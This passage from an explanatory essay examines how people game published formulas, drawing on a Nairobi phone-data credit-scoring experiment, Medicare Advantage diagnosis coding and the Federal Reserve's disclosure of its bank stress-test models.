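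The formulas for income show the difference on a smaller scale. High earners in the sample made more calls and sent fewer texts. The standard formula deducted 0.40 shillings for each text sent, and added 0.07 for each text received and 0.63 for each call made. The strategy-robust formula deducted only 0.11 for each text sent, plus 0.12 for each text sent or received in the evening, and otherwise did not count texts received. It still added 0.54 for each call made, because calls were harder to fake.

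### What disclosure cost

The researchers measured error as the typical gap, in dollars, between what the formula paid someone and what she should have received. They calculated it by squaring the gaps, averaging them and taking the square root. The results for all eight characteristics together, with standard errors in brackets, were:

| | Secret | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | $3.78 (0.08) | $4.64 (0.17) |
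| Strategy-robust rule | $3.71 (0.07) | $4.13 (0.13) |

Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23% (standard error 5.9 percentage points). Replacing the secret standard rule with a disclosed strategy-robust one raised the error by 9.3% (standard error 4.2 points), a 59% smaller increase. The standard error of that 59% is 18.7 points, so the strategy-robust method could plausibly have removed anywhere from about a fifth to nearly all of the increase.

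The 9.3% is the right figure for a lender that now uses a secret standard rule and is considering publishing a better one. Disclosing the strategy-robust rule raised its error by about 11% compared with keeping it secret. The July 2023 revision of an earlier version of the paper, *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2018), gave losses of 17% and 6%.

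The most secure result is that the strategy-robust rules had 11% lower error than the standard ones when both were disclosed (p = 0.021). For income alone, the difference was 5% and could easily be due to chance, since the comparison had only 164 weekly payments.

The estimated transparency cost of 23% is less secure. Many participants had already earned money from the same behaviours in the simple challenges, so Björkegren and colleagues repeated the analysis without them. The disclosed strategy-robust rules still beat the disclosed standard ones, with an error of $4.11 against $4.68. But the secret standard rules had an error of $5.12, higher than when they were disclosed. That figure has a large standard error, $0.45, so the result does not show that disclosure helped, but it does not support the 23% estimate either.

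When people could see the formula, 75% of the estimated changes in their behaviour were in the direction that raised their pay, though most were too small to distinguish from chance. When they could not see it, the share was 39%. People trying to look like high earners without knowing the formula seem, if anything, to have made fewer calls and sent more texts, both of which lowered their pay.

In the simulations by Ghalme and colleagues, wrong guesses like these made it a mistake to keep a strategy-robust rule secret, but the strategy-robust rule in Nairobi was more accurate when secret. This is probably because the payments did not depend on a pass mark. They rose and fell smoothly with behaviour, so a wrong guess cost people only a few shillings.

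The fitted model predicted errors much better for the strategy-robust rules than for the standard ones. For disclosed strategy-robust rules, it predicted an error of $4.02, close to the actual $4.13. For disclosed standard rules, it predicted $7.78, but the actual error was only $4.64. Gaming therefore harmed the standard rules far less than the estimated costs of gaming implied. Björkegren and colleagues infer that their method works by avoiding weights that invite heavy gaming, and that it may not need precise cost estimates. That is plausible, but people may also have needed more than a week to exploit a formula fully, in which case the standard rules' errors would have grown with time.

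### Weak predictions and a short trial

Phone use predicted little in this sample even before anyone gamed it. Ten measures together explained about 3% of the variation in income, and about the same for intelligence. For intelligence, the correct payment was either nothing or $10, so paying everyone $5 would have produced an error of $5.00. The standard formula did only slightly better, with an estimated error in the model of $4.97 when secret and $4.99 when disclosed. A lender with a more informative score has more accuracy to lose, and might also give the score's inputs more weight, which would make them more tempting to game.

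The researchers also chose the eight characteristics partly because the two methods gave different formulas for them. They acknowledge that this favours characteristics whose formulas are sensitive to gaming. The 23% and the 59% are therefore not estimates for a typical score. The researchers also chose how much gaming ability varies in the model beyond what people's technical skills explain. They first picked a value large enough to make the two methods differ, then kept it after comparing the model with several weeks of results. This choice matters a lot because a version of the model without this variation ranked the disclosed rules no better than one that assumed no gaming.

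The stakes were realistic for digital credit but small for most other purposes. Payments under disclosed rules averaged about $3.50 to $4, compared with $4.80 for a typical digital loan in Kenya at the time. Participants could keep the money, so they may have had more reason to game the score than an honest borrower, who has to repay the loan. Someone applying for a mortgage or a job has far more to gain than either the participants or a digital borrower.

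All the rules tested in the field were linear formulas with at most three inputs. The 2023 version of the paper extends the method to decision trees, which sort people through a series of yes-or-no questions, but the researchers did not test these on participants. A formula with hundreds of inputs would be harder for people to understand. It would also require many more cost estimates, which were expensive to obtain. The researchers spent 19 weeks paying people to change their behaviour and estimated costs for 64 of the more than 1,000 measures the app recorded.

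They also used the fitted model to simulate cheaper methods. For one, they asked 171 people, mostly online survey workers in the United States, to guess how Kenyans would respond to the rewards. The guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs, but a rule based on the guesses still reduced the simulated error of a disclosed income score from $3.88 to $3.64. A rule based on the measured costs reduced it to $3.59. Excluding the half of the behaviours that were easiest to change reduced it to $3.60, although the researchers needed the measured costs to identify them. Neither shortcut helped when the score predicted intelligence. A standard rule that was repeatedly retrained performed almost as well as the strategy-robust rule after about four rounds, but then got worse.

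A rough idea of which behaviours are easy to fake may thus achieve much of what the experiment did, at least for some scores. A designer who carefully measures how hard each behaviour is to fake also has to worry about how long those measurements will stay accurate. In the experiment, each formula was in use for only a week at a time and nobody was selling advice on how to beat it, whereas the con man in the Bloomberg story had months. In that time, someone could write a program that sends texts automatically, or sell tips to people who would never have worked out the formula themselves. A rule based on the old measurements would then give too much weight to behaviours that had become easy to fake.

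## Medicare Advantage: insurers supply the diagnoses that predict their payments

Private insurers in the United States will receive a projected $615 billion from Medicare in 2026 under a published formula that relies on diagnoses they supply. Medicare is the government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over and for some disabled people. Traditional Medicare pays doctors and hospitals for each service. In Medicare Advantage, the government instead pays an insurer a fixed monthly amount for each member, and the insurer covers that member's care. By July 2025, Medicare Advantage had about 35 million members, or 55% of those eligible. These figures come from *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), the latest annual review by the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), an independent agency that advises Congress.

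If Medicare paid insurers the same amount for every member, they would profit most by avoiding sick people. Medicare therefore pays more for members it expects to cost more, which is called risk adjustment. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, forecasts each member's costs for the coming year from age, sex, a few other personal details and the previous year's diagnoses. CMS keeps its own records of the personal details, but insurers supply the diagnoses. The designers foresaw that insurers might game the diagnoses they reported. Pope and colleagues, whom MedPAC quotes, wrote in 2004 that the disease categories should be specific enough to "minimize opportunities for gaming or discretionary coding".

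### One member's payment

The current model, V28, assigns a published coefficient to each personal characteristic and disease category. CMS adds up a member's coefficients to get her risk score, makes two adjustments and multiplies the result by a base rate:

payment = base rate × (sum of coefficients ÷ 1.079) × (1 − 0.059)

The adjustments are for 2027 and come from CMS's *Announcement of Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Advantage (MA) Capitation Rates* (2026). Scores in traditional Medicare have risen since CMS fitted the model, so CMS divides by 1.079 to keep the average there at 1. The 5.9% cut corrects for the way insurers record diagnoses. The base rate depends on the insurer's bid and on local costs, but the projected national average cost in traditional Medicare, $1,297.74 a month, can serve as an approximation here.

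A 67-year-old woman who lives at home and is not on Medicaid, the programme for people with low incomes, has a coefficient of 0.330 for her age and sex. If her insurer reports diabetes with chronic complications, the diagnosis adds 0.166, according to HCC Buddy's *Risk Adjustment Model*, a reference page for medical coders.

| | No diagnosis | Diabetes reported |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of coefficients | 0.330 | 0.496 |
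| Score after both adjustments | 0.288 | 0.433 |
| Monthly payment | $373 | $561 |

Reporting the diabetes brings the insurer about $188 more a month, or roughly $2,250 a year, whatever the woman's care costs. MedPAC puts the average for the 20 most common disease categories at about $3,400 a year. Insurers can calculate the scores with software that CMS releases, as Rajan (2026) reminds them in *Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Risk Adjustment Implementation Information*.

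### How insurers find more diagnoses

CMS receives most diagnoses in the records of ordinary visits to doctors and hospitals. Insurers then look for diagnoses missing from those records. In a chart review, nurses or medical assistants later read a member's medical notes and pick out conditions the doctor did not report. In a health risk assessment, a clinician reviews the member's health with her, either at a yearly check-up or on a home visit the insurer arranges. Some of the resulting diagnoses are based on little more than what the member says.

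Insurers use the data they already hold to decide where to look for missing diagnoses. For example, a patient may have a prescription for insulin but no record of diabetes. *CMS Takes Aim at Upcoding* (Patil and Graham, 2026) reports that insurers often hire outside firms or use AI to review the records and assign codes automatically. It cites a 2019 study by the health department's inspector general, which found that insurers almost always used chart reviews to add diagnoses rather than delete them.

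Some insurers also pay doctors to confirm diagnoses from a list, either for each completed form or for each code. Others own the doctors' practices. MedPAC describes a 2025 working paper by Meyers and colleagues, who followed patients whose doctors joined corporate practices, mostly in Florida, Texas and California. The patients' risk scores were 25% higher after two years and 35% higher after five. They did not use more care, and scores calculated from their prescriptions did not rise, so the patients are unlikely to have simply become sicker.

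To see how much money depends on these methods, MedPAC searched the 2022 records for disease categories that no ordinary visit supported. Chart reviews were the only source for 9.0 million of them, which brought insurers about $24 billion in 2023. Health risk assessments were the only source for 5.7 million, worth about $15 billion, around a fifth of it from home visits. MedPAC puts the total at $34 billion, or 8% of all payments to insurers. This is less than the sum of the two, presumably because some categories appeared in both kinds of record. Chart reviews bring insurers far more in extra payments than they cost to do.

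### Why true diagnoses can still distort the forecast

Some of the added diagnoses are false. The inspector general audited 30 or more insurance contracts for types of diagnosis that looked especially doubtful, and found that medical records did not support 70% of the diagnoses checked. The share was above 90% for some types, including acute stroke, where it was 96% among cases that appeared on a single doctor's record and on no hospital record. Most of these patients had probably had a stroke years before, which should not have affected the payment. The 70% does not apply to diagnoses in general, because the inspector general chose suspicious types to audit.

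Other added diagnoses are accurate but do little to predict next year's costs. A home visit may reveal a condition that no doctor treats that year. The diagnosis raises the payment as much as it would for someone who needs regular care for the condition.

An insurer may also be correcting an omission. Traditional Medicare pays doctors mostly for procedures, so they have little reason to list every condition. Adding the missing diagnoses can make the forecast less accurate, even though more complete records improved it for the tenant whose credit score ignored her rent. CMS fits the model to traditional Medicare's incomplete records, so the coefficients are right only for records with the same gaps.

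Suppose that 1,000 people in traditional Medicare each cost $5,000 a year, except that 100 of them have a condition that adds $1,000. Their doctors record it for only 50. The other 950 people include the 50 unrecorded patients, so their average cost is $5,053, and the model adds only $947 for the diagnosis. If an insurer covers 1,000 identical people and records the condition for all 100, the model predicts a total cost of $5,147,000, while the true total is $5,100,000. The insurer is overpaid by almost 1%, even though every diagnosis it reported is accurate.

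Adding a diagnosis in this way is gaming as defined at the start, because it changes the forecast without changing the cost. It need not involve fraud or even bad intentions, and an auditor who compares each code with the medical notes will find nothing wrong.

### How much coding adds to payments

Insurers tend to record more diagnoses, which researchers call coding intensity. MedPAC summarises a study of county-level data by Geruso and Layton (2020), which found that people's risk scores rose about 6% faster than in traditional Medicare during their first year with a private insurer, and about 2% faster in the second.

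MedPAC's own method assumes that two large groups of people who are alike in age, sex, Medicaid eligibility and whether they live in an institution are also equally ill on average, and it attributes any remaining difference in their risk scores to coding. By this method, Medicare Advantage enrollees' scores were 17% above those of comparable people in traditional Medicare in 2023 and 14% above in 2024, and MedPAC projects 10% for 2026. The 5.9% cut offsets part of this, which leaves scores about 4% too high and adds $22 billion to payments in 2026.

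The method would overstate the effect of coding if insurers' members were sicker than people of the same age and sex in traditional Medicare. MedPAC says that adding further characteristics made little difference. It also cites Oseran and colleagues, who used medical records and laboratory results to compare the two groups directly. High blood pressure, high cholesterol, obesity and chronic kidney disease were no more common among insurers' members, but diabetes was more common. Yet Kronick and colleagues found that insurers reported obesity 96% more often than traditional Medicare did, and one stage of kidney disease 56% more often. This is strong evidence that coding explains most of the gap. Three recent studies with different methods, including Kronick's, gave overall estimates slightly higher than MedPAC's.

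The size of the gap in 2026 is less certain. MedPAC's figure of 10% is a projection based on a single year of scores under V28. In March 2025, MedPAC projected a gap of 16% for 2025, but it has since lowered this to 12%, partly because new data showed slower growth in coding since the pandemic.

CMS must decide each year how large a cut is needed, and in April 2026 it found that 5.9% was sufficient for 2027. MedPAC calculated that removing the whole effect in 2026 would have required a cut of 9.3%. Some commenters on CMS's plans cited MedPAC and wanted a larger cut. Others argued that V28 had already narrowed the gap considerably and that further reductions would leave insurers with too little money. CMS does not name the commenters, who included insurers. It also gave no estimate of the gap in its reply, so it is hard to tell where its analysis differs from MedPAC's.

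Coding is the smaller part of what MedPAC considers excess payment. It estimates that Medicare will pay insurers 14% more in 2026 than the same people would have cost in traditional Medicare, a difference of $76 billion. About $57 billion of this comes from favourable selection, which means that people who join private plans tend to cost less than their risk scores predict even before an insurer has recorded anything about them. Some people with a given set of illnesses simply see doctors less often, for example. Favourable selection makes the forecast wrong, but it isn't gaming of the data, and none of the measures against coding would remove it. (The two amounts add up to $79 billion. MedPAC subtracts $3 billion because insurers would otherwise have cost slightly less than traditional Medicare.)

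### One cut for every insurer

CMS has reduced all insurers' risk scores by a fixed percentage since 2010. The law has required a reduction of at least about 5.9% since 2018, and CMS has never exceeded the legal minimum.

Such a cut can correct the average but not the differences between insurers, as in the worked example of people with different gaming abilities. In 2024, coding by the ten largest insurers ranged from about 8% below traditional Medicare's level to about 20% above it. An insurer that records diagnoses exactly as traditional Medicare does ends up with scores 5.9% too low, while one that codes 20% more heavily ends up with scores 13% too high (1.20 × 0.941 = 1.13). About half of all insurers, with 16% of the members, coded so little in 2024 that the cut lowered their scores by more than their coding had raised them. Raising the cut to 9.3% would remove the average effect but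 would leave the first insurer's scores 9.3% too low and the second's still 9% too high.

The cut also does little to discourage coding. An insurer keeps 94% of the value of every diagnosis it adds, and it loses the same percentage whether or not it adds any. The cut takes about $23 a month from the insurer of the 67-year-old woman with no diagnoses, even though her score rests entirely on her age and sex. A few commenters asked CMS to apply the cut only to the part of the score that comes from diagnoses. CMS replied that it applies the cut as the law requires.

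Insurers that code heavily can use the extra money to attract members. MedPAC gives an example of three insurers that cover the same people at a cost of $900 a month. Two have the same middling quality rating, but one reports an average risk score of 0.97 and the other 1.03. The first gets $15 a month per member to spend on extras such as dental care or lower charges, and the second gets $52. The third has a risk score of 0.97 and the top quality rating, and it gets $49. In this example, recording enough extra diagnoses to raise the risk score by 0.06 brings in $3 a month more per member than having the top quality rating.

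MedPAC has suggested sorting insurers into groups with high, medium and low coding and applying a different cut to each. This would be fairer and would give insurers some reason to limit their coding, since heavier coding could move them into a group with a larger cut. Several commenters suggested the same in 2026, but CMS kept the uniform cut.

### Changing what each diagnosis is worth

For V28 of the model, CMS reviewed which conditions insurers reported more often than traditional Medicare did and removed more than 2,000 diagnosis codes, according to the AAFP, an association of family doctors. One code was for angina, a type of chest pain, which the heaviest-coding fifth of contracts had reported 2.5 times as often as traditional Medicare.

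For some other conditions, CMS kept the diagnosis but reduced what insurers could gain by exaggerating it. The previous model, V24, gave more weight to diabetes with complications than to diabetes without them. Compared with traditional Medicare, insurers reported uncomplicated diabetes less often and complicated diabetes far more often. V28 gives every level of diabetes the same coefficient, so an insurer gains nothing by adding a complication. The coefficient for diabetes with chronic complications fell from 0.302 to 0.166. Frankel and Kartik recommend a similar approach, giving less weight to the inputs that are easiest to manipulate. The drawback is that the model no longer accounts for the difference in cost between mild and severe diabetes.

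CMS phased V28 in over three years, starting in 2024, and calculated everyone's scores under both models in the first year, so MedPAC could compare them directly. Coding intensity was about 18% under V24 and 9% under V28. It fell by 23 percentage points on average for insurers that had coded more than 25% above traditional Medicare, and by less than 2 points for those that had coded below traditional levels. The drop varied even among insurers with similar starting points. Three that were between 14.5% and 14.9% under V24 fell to 11.8%, 8.6% and 0.5% under V28.

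This is the clearest success among the countermeasures, but it may shrink. The 2024 scores use diagnoses from 2023, before V28 had affected any payments, so the comparison shows the effect of applying new weights to old coding behaviour. Insurers have since had time to learn which diagnoses still raise payments. When CMS removed heavily coded diagnoses from an earlier version of the model, coding intensity grew faster during the changeover, and MedPAC acknowledges that its projection does not explicitly allow for a similar response now.

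In January 2026, CMS proposed to refit the V28 coefficients using diagnoses from 2023 and costs from 2024, in place of data from 2018 and 2019. The proposals for 2027 drew a record of nearly 47,000 comments, according to Becker's *CMS hikes Medicare Advantage rate 2.48% for 2027*. Many opponents of the refit said that it would come too soon after V28 or would reduce payments for common chronic illnesses. CMS dropped the refit for 2027 to give the market more time, although it warned that a model becomes less accurate as it ages. As a result, payments to insurers will fall by less than they would have. According to CMS's summary of its decisions, *2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rate Announcement* (2026), the new coefficients and their scaling factor would have lowered payments by 3.32% on average, whereas updating the scaling factor alone lowers them by 1.12%.

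CMS refits this model using data only from traditional Medicare, so insurers cannot affect the coefficients by changing what they report. This differs from the retraining that theorists study. But anything unusual in traditional Medicare still affects the coefficients. In 2024, about 56,000 traditional Medicare patients had extremely high spending on skin substitutes, products for treating wounds. Refitting the model would have raised the weight on skin conditions by 43%. When CMS repeated the calculation with the prices of these products cut by 90%, the increase was 9.5%.

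CMS could also fit the model to insurers' own records. The coefficients would then reflect how thoroughly insurers code, and the law would no longer require the 5.9% cut. But insurers would supply both the inputs and the data that determine the coefficients. UnitedHealth Group, the largest insurer, has 29% of all members and could expect its own coding to influence the next model. The theory's guarantees for retraining don't account for that possibility.

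### Auditing the records

CMS requires each diagnosis to come from a hospital stay or a face-to-face visit, which can be by video, and to be supported by the patient's medical notes. It audits diagnoses after it has paid. Under the method it used for payments up to 2017, it chose about 5% of contracts a year and examined 201 members in each. In a contract with 20,000 members, any one false diagnosis had roughly a 1 in 2,000 chance of being checked.

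Insurers had to repay money only for members in the audit sample. An audit of 37 contracts for 2007 found overpayment rates well above 10% in most of them, but CMS recovered $13.7 million because the sample contained only 7,437 people. CMS audited no payments for the next three years. An insurer that expected to repay only the overpayments an auditor found would have had little reason to stop collecting them.

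In 2023, CMS issued a rule that allowed it to apply the error rate in a sample to a much larger group of members, starting with payments for 2018. The insurer Humana sued, disputing CMS's withdrawal of an allowance it had promised in 2012 for the different documentation standards in traditional Medicare. The insurers' argument has some force, because if the records used to fit the model also contain unsupported diagnoses, the coefficients already reflect them, and an insurer with perfect records might receive too little. In May 2025, CMS announced that it would audit every contract, but that September a federal court in Texas struck down the 2023 rule because CMS had changed its justification without proper consultation. CMS has filed a notice of appeal, and MedPAC considers the amount CMS can recover uncertain.

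Even a complete audit would solve only part of the problem, because it would remove the diagnosis of a stroke that never happened but leave in place true diagnoses that traditional Medicare would not have recorded. MedPAC says the overlap between unsupported diagnoses and coding intensity is unknown.

### Excluding diagnoses that no visit supports

CMS can also refuse to count diagnoses from the sources that insurers find easiest to exploit. In April 2026, it decided to exclude diagnoses from unlinked chart reviews. A chart review is unlinked when the insurer submits a diagnosis without identifying the record of the visit it came from. Insurers submitted 88.8 million unlinked chart review records in 2023. CMS tried to match them to visits by patient, doctor and date, allowing the dates to differ by up to three days, and found no match for about 85%.

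Most commenters opposed a complete exclusion. They argued that technical problems sometimes prevent insurers from linking a valid diagnosis to a visit record, and that smaller insurers would suffer most. CMS replied that insurers must report every service they provide, including those that generate no bill, so a visit record should always exist. But it made an exception for members who have switched insurers, because the new insurer may not have the old one's records. CMS expects the exclusion to lower payments by 1.53% on average, compared with 1.78% without the exception.

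CMS later postponed the start. Rajan told insurers in July 2026 that payments from January to June 2027 would still include these diagnoses. CMS will exclude them starting in July 2027 and adjust the earlier payments at the same time, so insurers get more time to adapt but will not keep the money paid for these diagnoses.

The exclusion may achieve less than CMS expects. Chart reviews of all kinds were the sole support for 6% of payments in 2023, and those linked to a visit still count. One commenter pointed out that insurers can recover the excluded diagnoses by linking them to a visit. CMS seems to accept this, since it believes insurers could link many of the records or should have reported them as visits in the first place. It describes the purpose as reliable data, not a particular reduction in scores. Linking does at least give an auditor a specific visit to check. CMS also expects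 the underlying trend in coding to raise average risk scores in private plans by 2.5% in 2027, which is more than the exclusion lowers them.

The No UPCODE Act, a bipartisan Senate bill reintroduced in March 2025, would go further and also exclude diagnoses from linked chart reviews and health risk assessments. Patil and Graham report an official estimate that it would save $124 billion over ten years. MedPAC has recommended since 2016 that CMS ignore diagnoses found only in health risk assessments, and it regards excluding chart reviews as consistent with that advice. Some commenters objected that a chronic illness may not lead to a visit every year, so strict rules would make some patients look healthier than they are. MedPAC's recommendation would help with this because it would also have CMS use two years of diagnoses instead of one. The extra year would also fill some gaps in traditional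 Medicare's records, which would narrow the difference in recorded diagnoses that insurers now profit from.

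## US bank stress tests: the regulator publishes its loss models

For more than a decade, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, tested large banks with models that it described only in outline. It put the full equations and coefficients online in October 2025, and its board voted in September 2026 to publish them every year. The Fed warned in its analysis that disclosure could help banks game the test. The one governor who voted against annual publication gave the same warning, but disagreed with the Fed about whether the benefits outweighed that risk.

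Medicare insurers game their formula mainly by adding to their records, but a bank can keep accurate records and still game a stress test by changing what it owns on the date the test uses.

### From loan records to a capital buffer

A bank's capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. The stress test estimates how much capital a severe recession would use up, so that the Federal Reserve can make the bank hold enough in advance. The Fed's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), the proposal that opened the models to public comment, describes the steps in this estimate.

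Banks with at least $100 billion in assets send the Fed up to 17 reports a year, some of which cover individual loans and trading positions. The Fed then writes a scenario. In the 2026 scenario, according to regreport.info's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026), unemployment rose by nearly 5.5 points to 10%, house prices fell by about 30% and commercial property prices fell by 39%. The Fed uses 21 models to project each bank's losses and income over nine quarters from the scenario and the bank's data. For banks that trade heavily, the Fed also applies a "global market shock", a sudden change in thousands of prices and interest rates, to the positions they held on one day.

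The result determines the bank's stress capital buffer:

buffer = starting capital ratio − lowest projected capital ratio + a year's planned dividends

The capital ratio is capital divided by risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more. Dividends are also a percentage of risk-weighted assets, and the buffer cannot be less than 2.5%. Suppose a bank has $1 trillion in risk-weighted assets, its ratio would fall from 12% to 9% in the scenario, and it plans to pay dividends worth 0.5%. It must hold a buffer of 3.5%, or $35 billion, on top of the basic minimum. If it lowers its projected losses by $2 billion, its buffer falls by about $2 billion (ignoring tax), and it can pay that money to shareholders or use it to support more lending.

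The Fed's figures are conditional projections of what each bank would lose in the test's recession, which the Fed does not expect to happen. That makes gaming hard to detect. CMS finds out what a Medicare member's care cost soon after forecasting it, but the Fed can compare its projections with real losses only when a similar recession arrives, and by then it is too late to ask banks for more capital.

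If a bank sells its riskiest loans and stays out of that business, that is an improvement and not gaming, because its real losses would fall along with the projected ones.

### How the models became public

The first test, in 2009, was an emergency measure to restore confidence in the banks. It covered 19 of them and found that ten needed a total of $75 billion in extra capital. Michael Barr, who worked at the Treasury during that test, became the Fed's vice chair for supervision in 2022 and has since given up that post but remains a governor. He recounts what followed in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025). For some years the Fed could also object to a bank's plans if it judged the planning itself to be poor. Banks complained that this was subjective and that the whole process was unpredictable. In 2020 the Fed dropped this kind of objection and tied each bank's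 capital buffer directly to its projected losses.

The Fed began publishing its approach to designing scenarios in 2013. In 2019 it also began publishing the structure of the models, their most important variables and the loss rates they estimated for some hypothetical loan portfolios. A bank could therefore tell which features of its business mattered but could not calculate its result exactly.

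In December 2024 the Fed announced that it would seek comment on all its models and scenarios, and that month bank trade associations sued it. SIFMA (2026), a trade association for securities firms and banks, sets out their argument in a letter written with other groups. They say the models and scenarios have the force of law because the test imposes binding capital requirements, so the government must publish them for comment as it does other rules. This argument relies on the closer link between test and buffer that banks had welcomed in 2020.

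The Fed published the documentation for its loss models in October 2025, together with a proposal to make such disclosure routine. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) objected that the Fed should first have asked whether disclosure was a good idea, since it cannot make a published model secret again.

In February 2026 the board froze every bank's buffer until 2027, when it could use models revised after public comment. Michelle Bowman, Barr's successor as vice chair for supervision, said in Bloomberg's *Fed Unveils Stress Test Criteria as Agency Overhauls Exams* (2026) that waiting would let the Fed "correct any deficiencies in our supervisory models". Barr dissented in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (2026) because the frozen buffers no longer reflected the banks' risks.

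The 2026 test went ahead anyway, and *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the banks' combined capital fell less than in any test since the 2020 reform. This is not evidence that the banks gamed the published models, because the Federal Reserve (2026) mostly reused its 2025 models for that round and, with the buffers frozen, banks had little to gain from a better result.

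Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* that the board adopted the final rules on 30 September 2026 by 6 votes to 1, with Barr voting against. The Fed will now invite comments each year on its scenarios and on any important change to its models. From 2028 it will also base each bank's buffer on the average of the bank's last two test results.

### The macro hedges

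Barr's main example of gaming dates from the late 2010s, when some banks bought "macro hedges", contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. These short-term contracts were cheap because investors thought such a recession extremely unlikely. They reduced projected losses by billions of dollars at some banks.

Suppose a bank pays $10 million for a three-month contract that will pay it $2 billion if share prices halve. If the bank holds the contract on the day the Fed examines its positions, its projected loss falls by $2 billion. In a real downturn, share prices might take a year to halve. The first contract would expire before then, and each replacement would cost more as investors saw the danger. Barr says keeping such hedges would have become too expensive, so they gave the banks no credible protection. Supervisors eventually dealt with the practice.

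Banks were able to do this while the models were still partly secret, because a bank needs only a rough idea of the test recession to insure itself against it. Supporters of disclosure could conclude that secrecy was not protecting the test, but Barr argues that banks would do far more with the full equations. He seems right about a different kind of gaming, in which a bank looks for assets whose losses the models underestimate, because the bank would need the loss rates to find them. But the macro hedges are a single example from an opponent of disclosure, who does not name the banks or give a total.

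Hedges can also make a bank safer if it keeps them. The Financial Services Forum's *Fed Proposal Marks Progress in Improving Stress Test Transparency* reports that bank associations want the Fed's models to recognise more of the effects of hedging. This change would reward banks with lasting hedges, but the Fed would have to distinguish those from hedges held only until the test is over, which it cannot do from a snapshot of one day's positions.

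### Barr's case against publication

Barr expects banks to compare the Fed's loss rates with their own estimates and move into assets where the Fed's are lower. If a bank thinks a type of property loan would lose 8% in a recession and the Fed's model projects 5%, the bank can collect the higher interest that goes with the risk while holding capital for only part of it. Barr also expects more window dressing, in which banks briefly make their balance sheets look safer around the test date.

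All the banks will see the same equations, so they may all move into the same assets. When many banks hold an asset whose risk the Fed's models underestimate, they lose money at the same time and have to sell to each other. Theoretical models of gaming leave out this danger and treat each person who games as adding one more error to the designer's total. The problem could get worse if banks also copy the Fed's models for their own use and spend less on measuring risk independently.

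His objection to the comment process concerns the models rather than the data. Banks will complain about loss rates that are too high and keep quiet about those that are too low. If the Fed answers complaints on their merits, it will correct errors in only one direction, and capital requirements will drift down even though each correction is justified. He calls this a "one-way ratchet". The Fed also hopes to hear from academics and financial analysts, but they have much less money at stake than the banks.

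Some of Barr's objections do not concern gaming. Banks hold more capital than required because test results are uncertain, and he expects them to hold less once they can predict their requirements. He also calculates that the Fed's proposed models for credit, market and operational losses would have raised projected capital ratios in the 2024 or 2025 tests by about one percentage point, or $115 billion, even without any response from banks.

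The Fed replied that a new model of banks' income would largely offset this. Barr doubts that the offset will last, because the income model would draw on the industry's own estimates of fees and expenses, and banks would have a reason to make those estimates more optimistic. Banks would then be shaping the figures they supply, much as Medicare insurers do. When the Fed adopted the final rules, it asked for comments on improving the part of the model that covers income other than interest.

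### The Fed's defences against gaming

The Fed's proposal acknowledges that disclosure could help banks arrange their assets to minimise capital requirements, that risks could then build up where the models underestimate losses, and that banks could become more alike. As its main defence, the Fed proposed applying the recession scenario to banks' balance sheets on 30 September instead of 31 December. It could then publish the scenario for comment after banks had lost the chance to adjust to its details. However, the balance sheets would be three months older, and the trade associations asked the Fed to keep the December date because they expected the change to make results more volatile.

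The Fed also proposed to choose the day for the global market shock from a whole year instead of five months. A bank that wanted to look safe on an unknown day would have to limit its trading all year, which would actually make it safer. This is an easy way to make manipulation harder, although it works only against temporary changes.

In its scenario guides, the Fed uses the same starting point for the euro area, Britain and Japan, with output falling 7.5% below its expected path. In the financial crisis of 2007–09, the shortfall was about 6% in the euro area and Britain and about 10% in Japan. The Fed chose a single figure because a lasting difference could encourage banks to lend more wherever the scenario was mildest. It can still vary the figure within limits in a given year. Like CMS with its single coefficient for diabetes, the Fed gave up some accuracy to remove a reason for gaming.

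None of this protects the test from a bank that spends all year holding assets whose losses the models underestimate. Such a bank doesn't need to know the date or details of the scenario, because it can see from the published coefficients which assets to prefer. The Fed concluded that the benefits of its proposal justified the costs, but it did not estimate how much gaming would increase or how far this would lower capital. Barr criticised the omission but did not offer an estimate either.

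### What banks and supporters expect to gain

Bowman defended disclosure partly as a matter of fairness. In regreport.info's *Fed opens stress tests to public comment* (2025), she says that banks should face clear and transparent rules, and that the Fed made its commitment to try to avoid litigation. The Fed adds that investors could assess banks better and people would be more confident that neither the banks nor their supervisors had arranged the results.

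The Fed also expects outsiders to find errors, and cites an appeal that Goldman Sachs won in 2024 over the model of banks' income. That case shows that a bank can find a mistake the Fed has missed, but Goldman did so when the Fed disclosed only part of its models. The case also fits Barr's prediction about which mistakes banks will report, since a bank does not appeal a capital buffer that is too small.

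Publishing the models probably benefits banks most by helping them plan. A bank that can calculate how a new line of business will affect its capital buffer can decide more confidently whether to enter it, and the Fed thinks this may increase lending. But a bank can use the same calculation to find assets whose risk the models underestimate, so any disclosure of the coefficients that helps banks plan will also help them find those assets.

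According to 鲍, in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, the Fed expects the final rules to reduce yearly swings in capital requirements by about half without materially changing their overall level. Averaging alone could produce a reduction of this size. If a bank's result in year t is x(t), the average of two results changes from one year to the next by

(x(t) + x(t−1))/2 − (x(t−1) + x(t−2))/2 = (x(t) − x(t−2))/2

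If stress test results vary independently from year to year, a two-year average typically changes half as much from one year to the next as the results themselves. The Fed could have averaged results to make requirements steadier while keeping its equations secret, so the reduction in volatility supports averaging but not disclosure.

### When partial disclosure is best

*Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2023) compares publishing a stress test's models with keeping them secret. Banks game the model if the regulator reveals it, but they may avoid useful lending if it stays secret because they are afraid of failing the test.

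An example with invented numbers shows how both can happen. A bank has enough capital to absorb $4 million in losses, and it can make $100 million or $200 million of a new kind of loan. It earns $1 million on the smaller amount and $2 million on the larger, but failing the test would cost it $3 million. The regulator's model gives these loans a loss rate of 2%, 4% or 8%, and the bank considers the three equally likely. If the model's rate is 2%, it is too low, and the loans would actually lose 4% in a recession.

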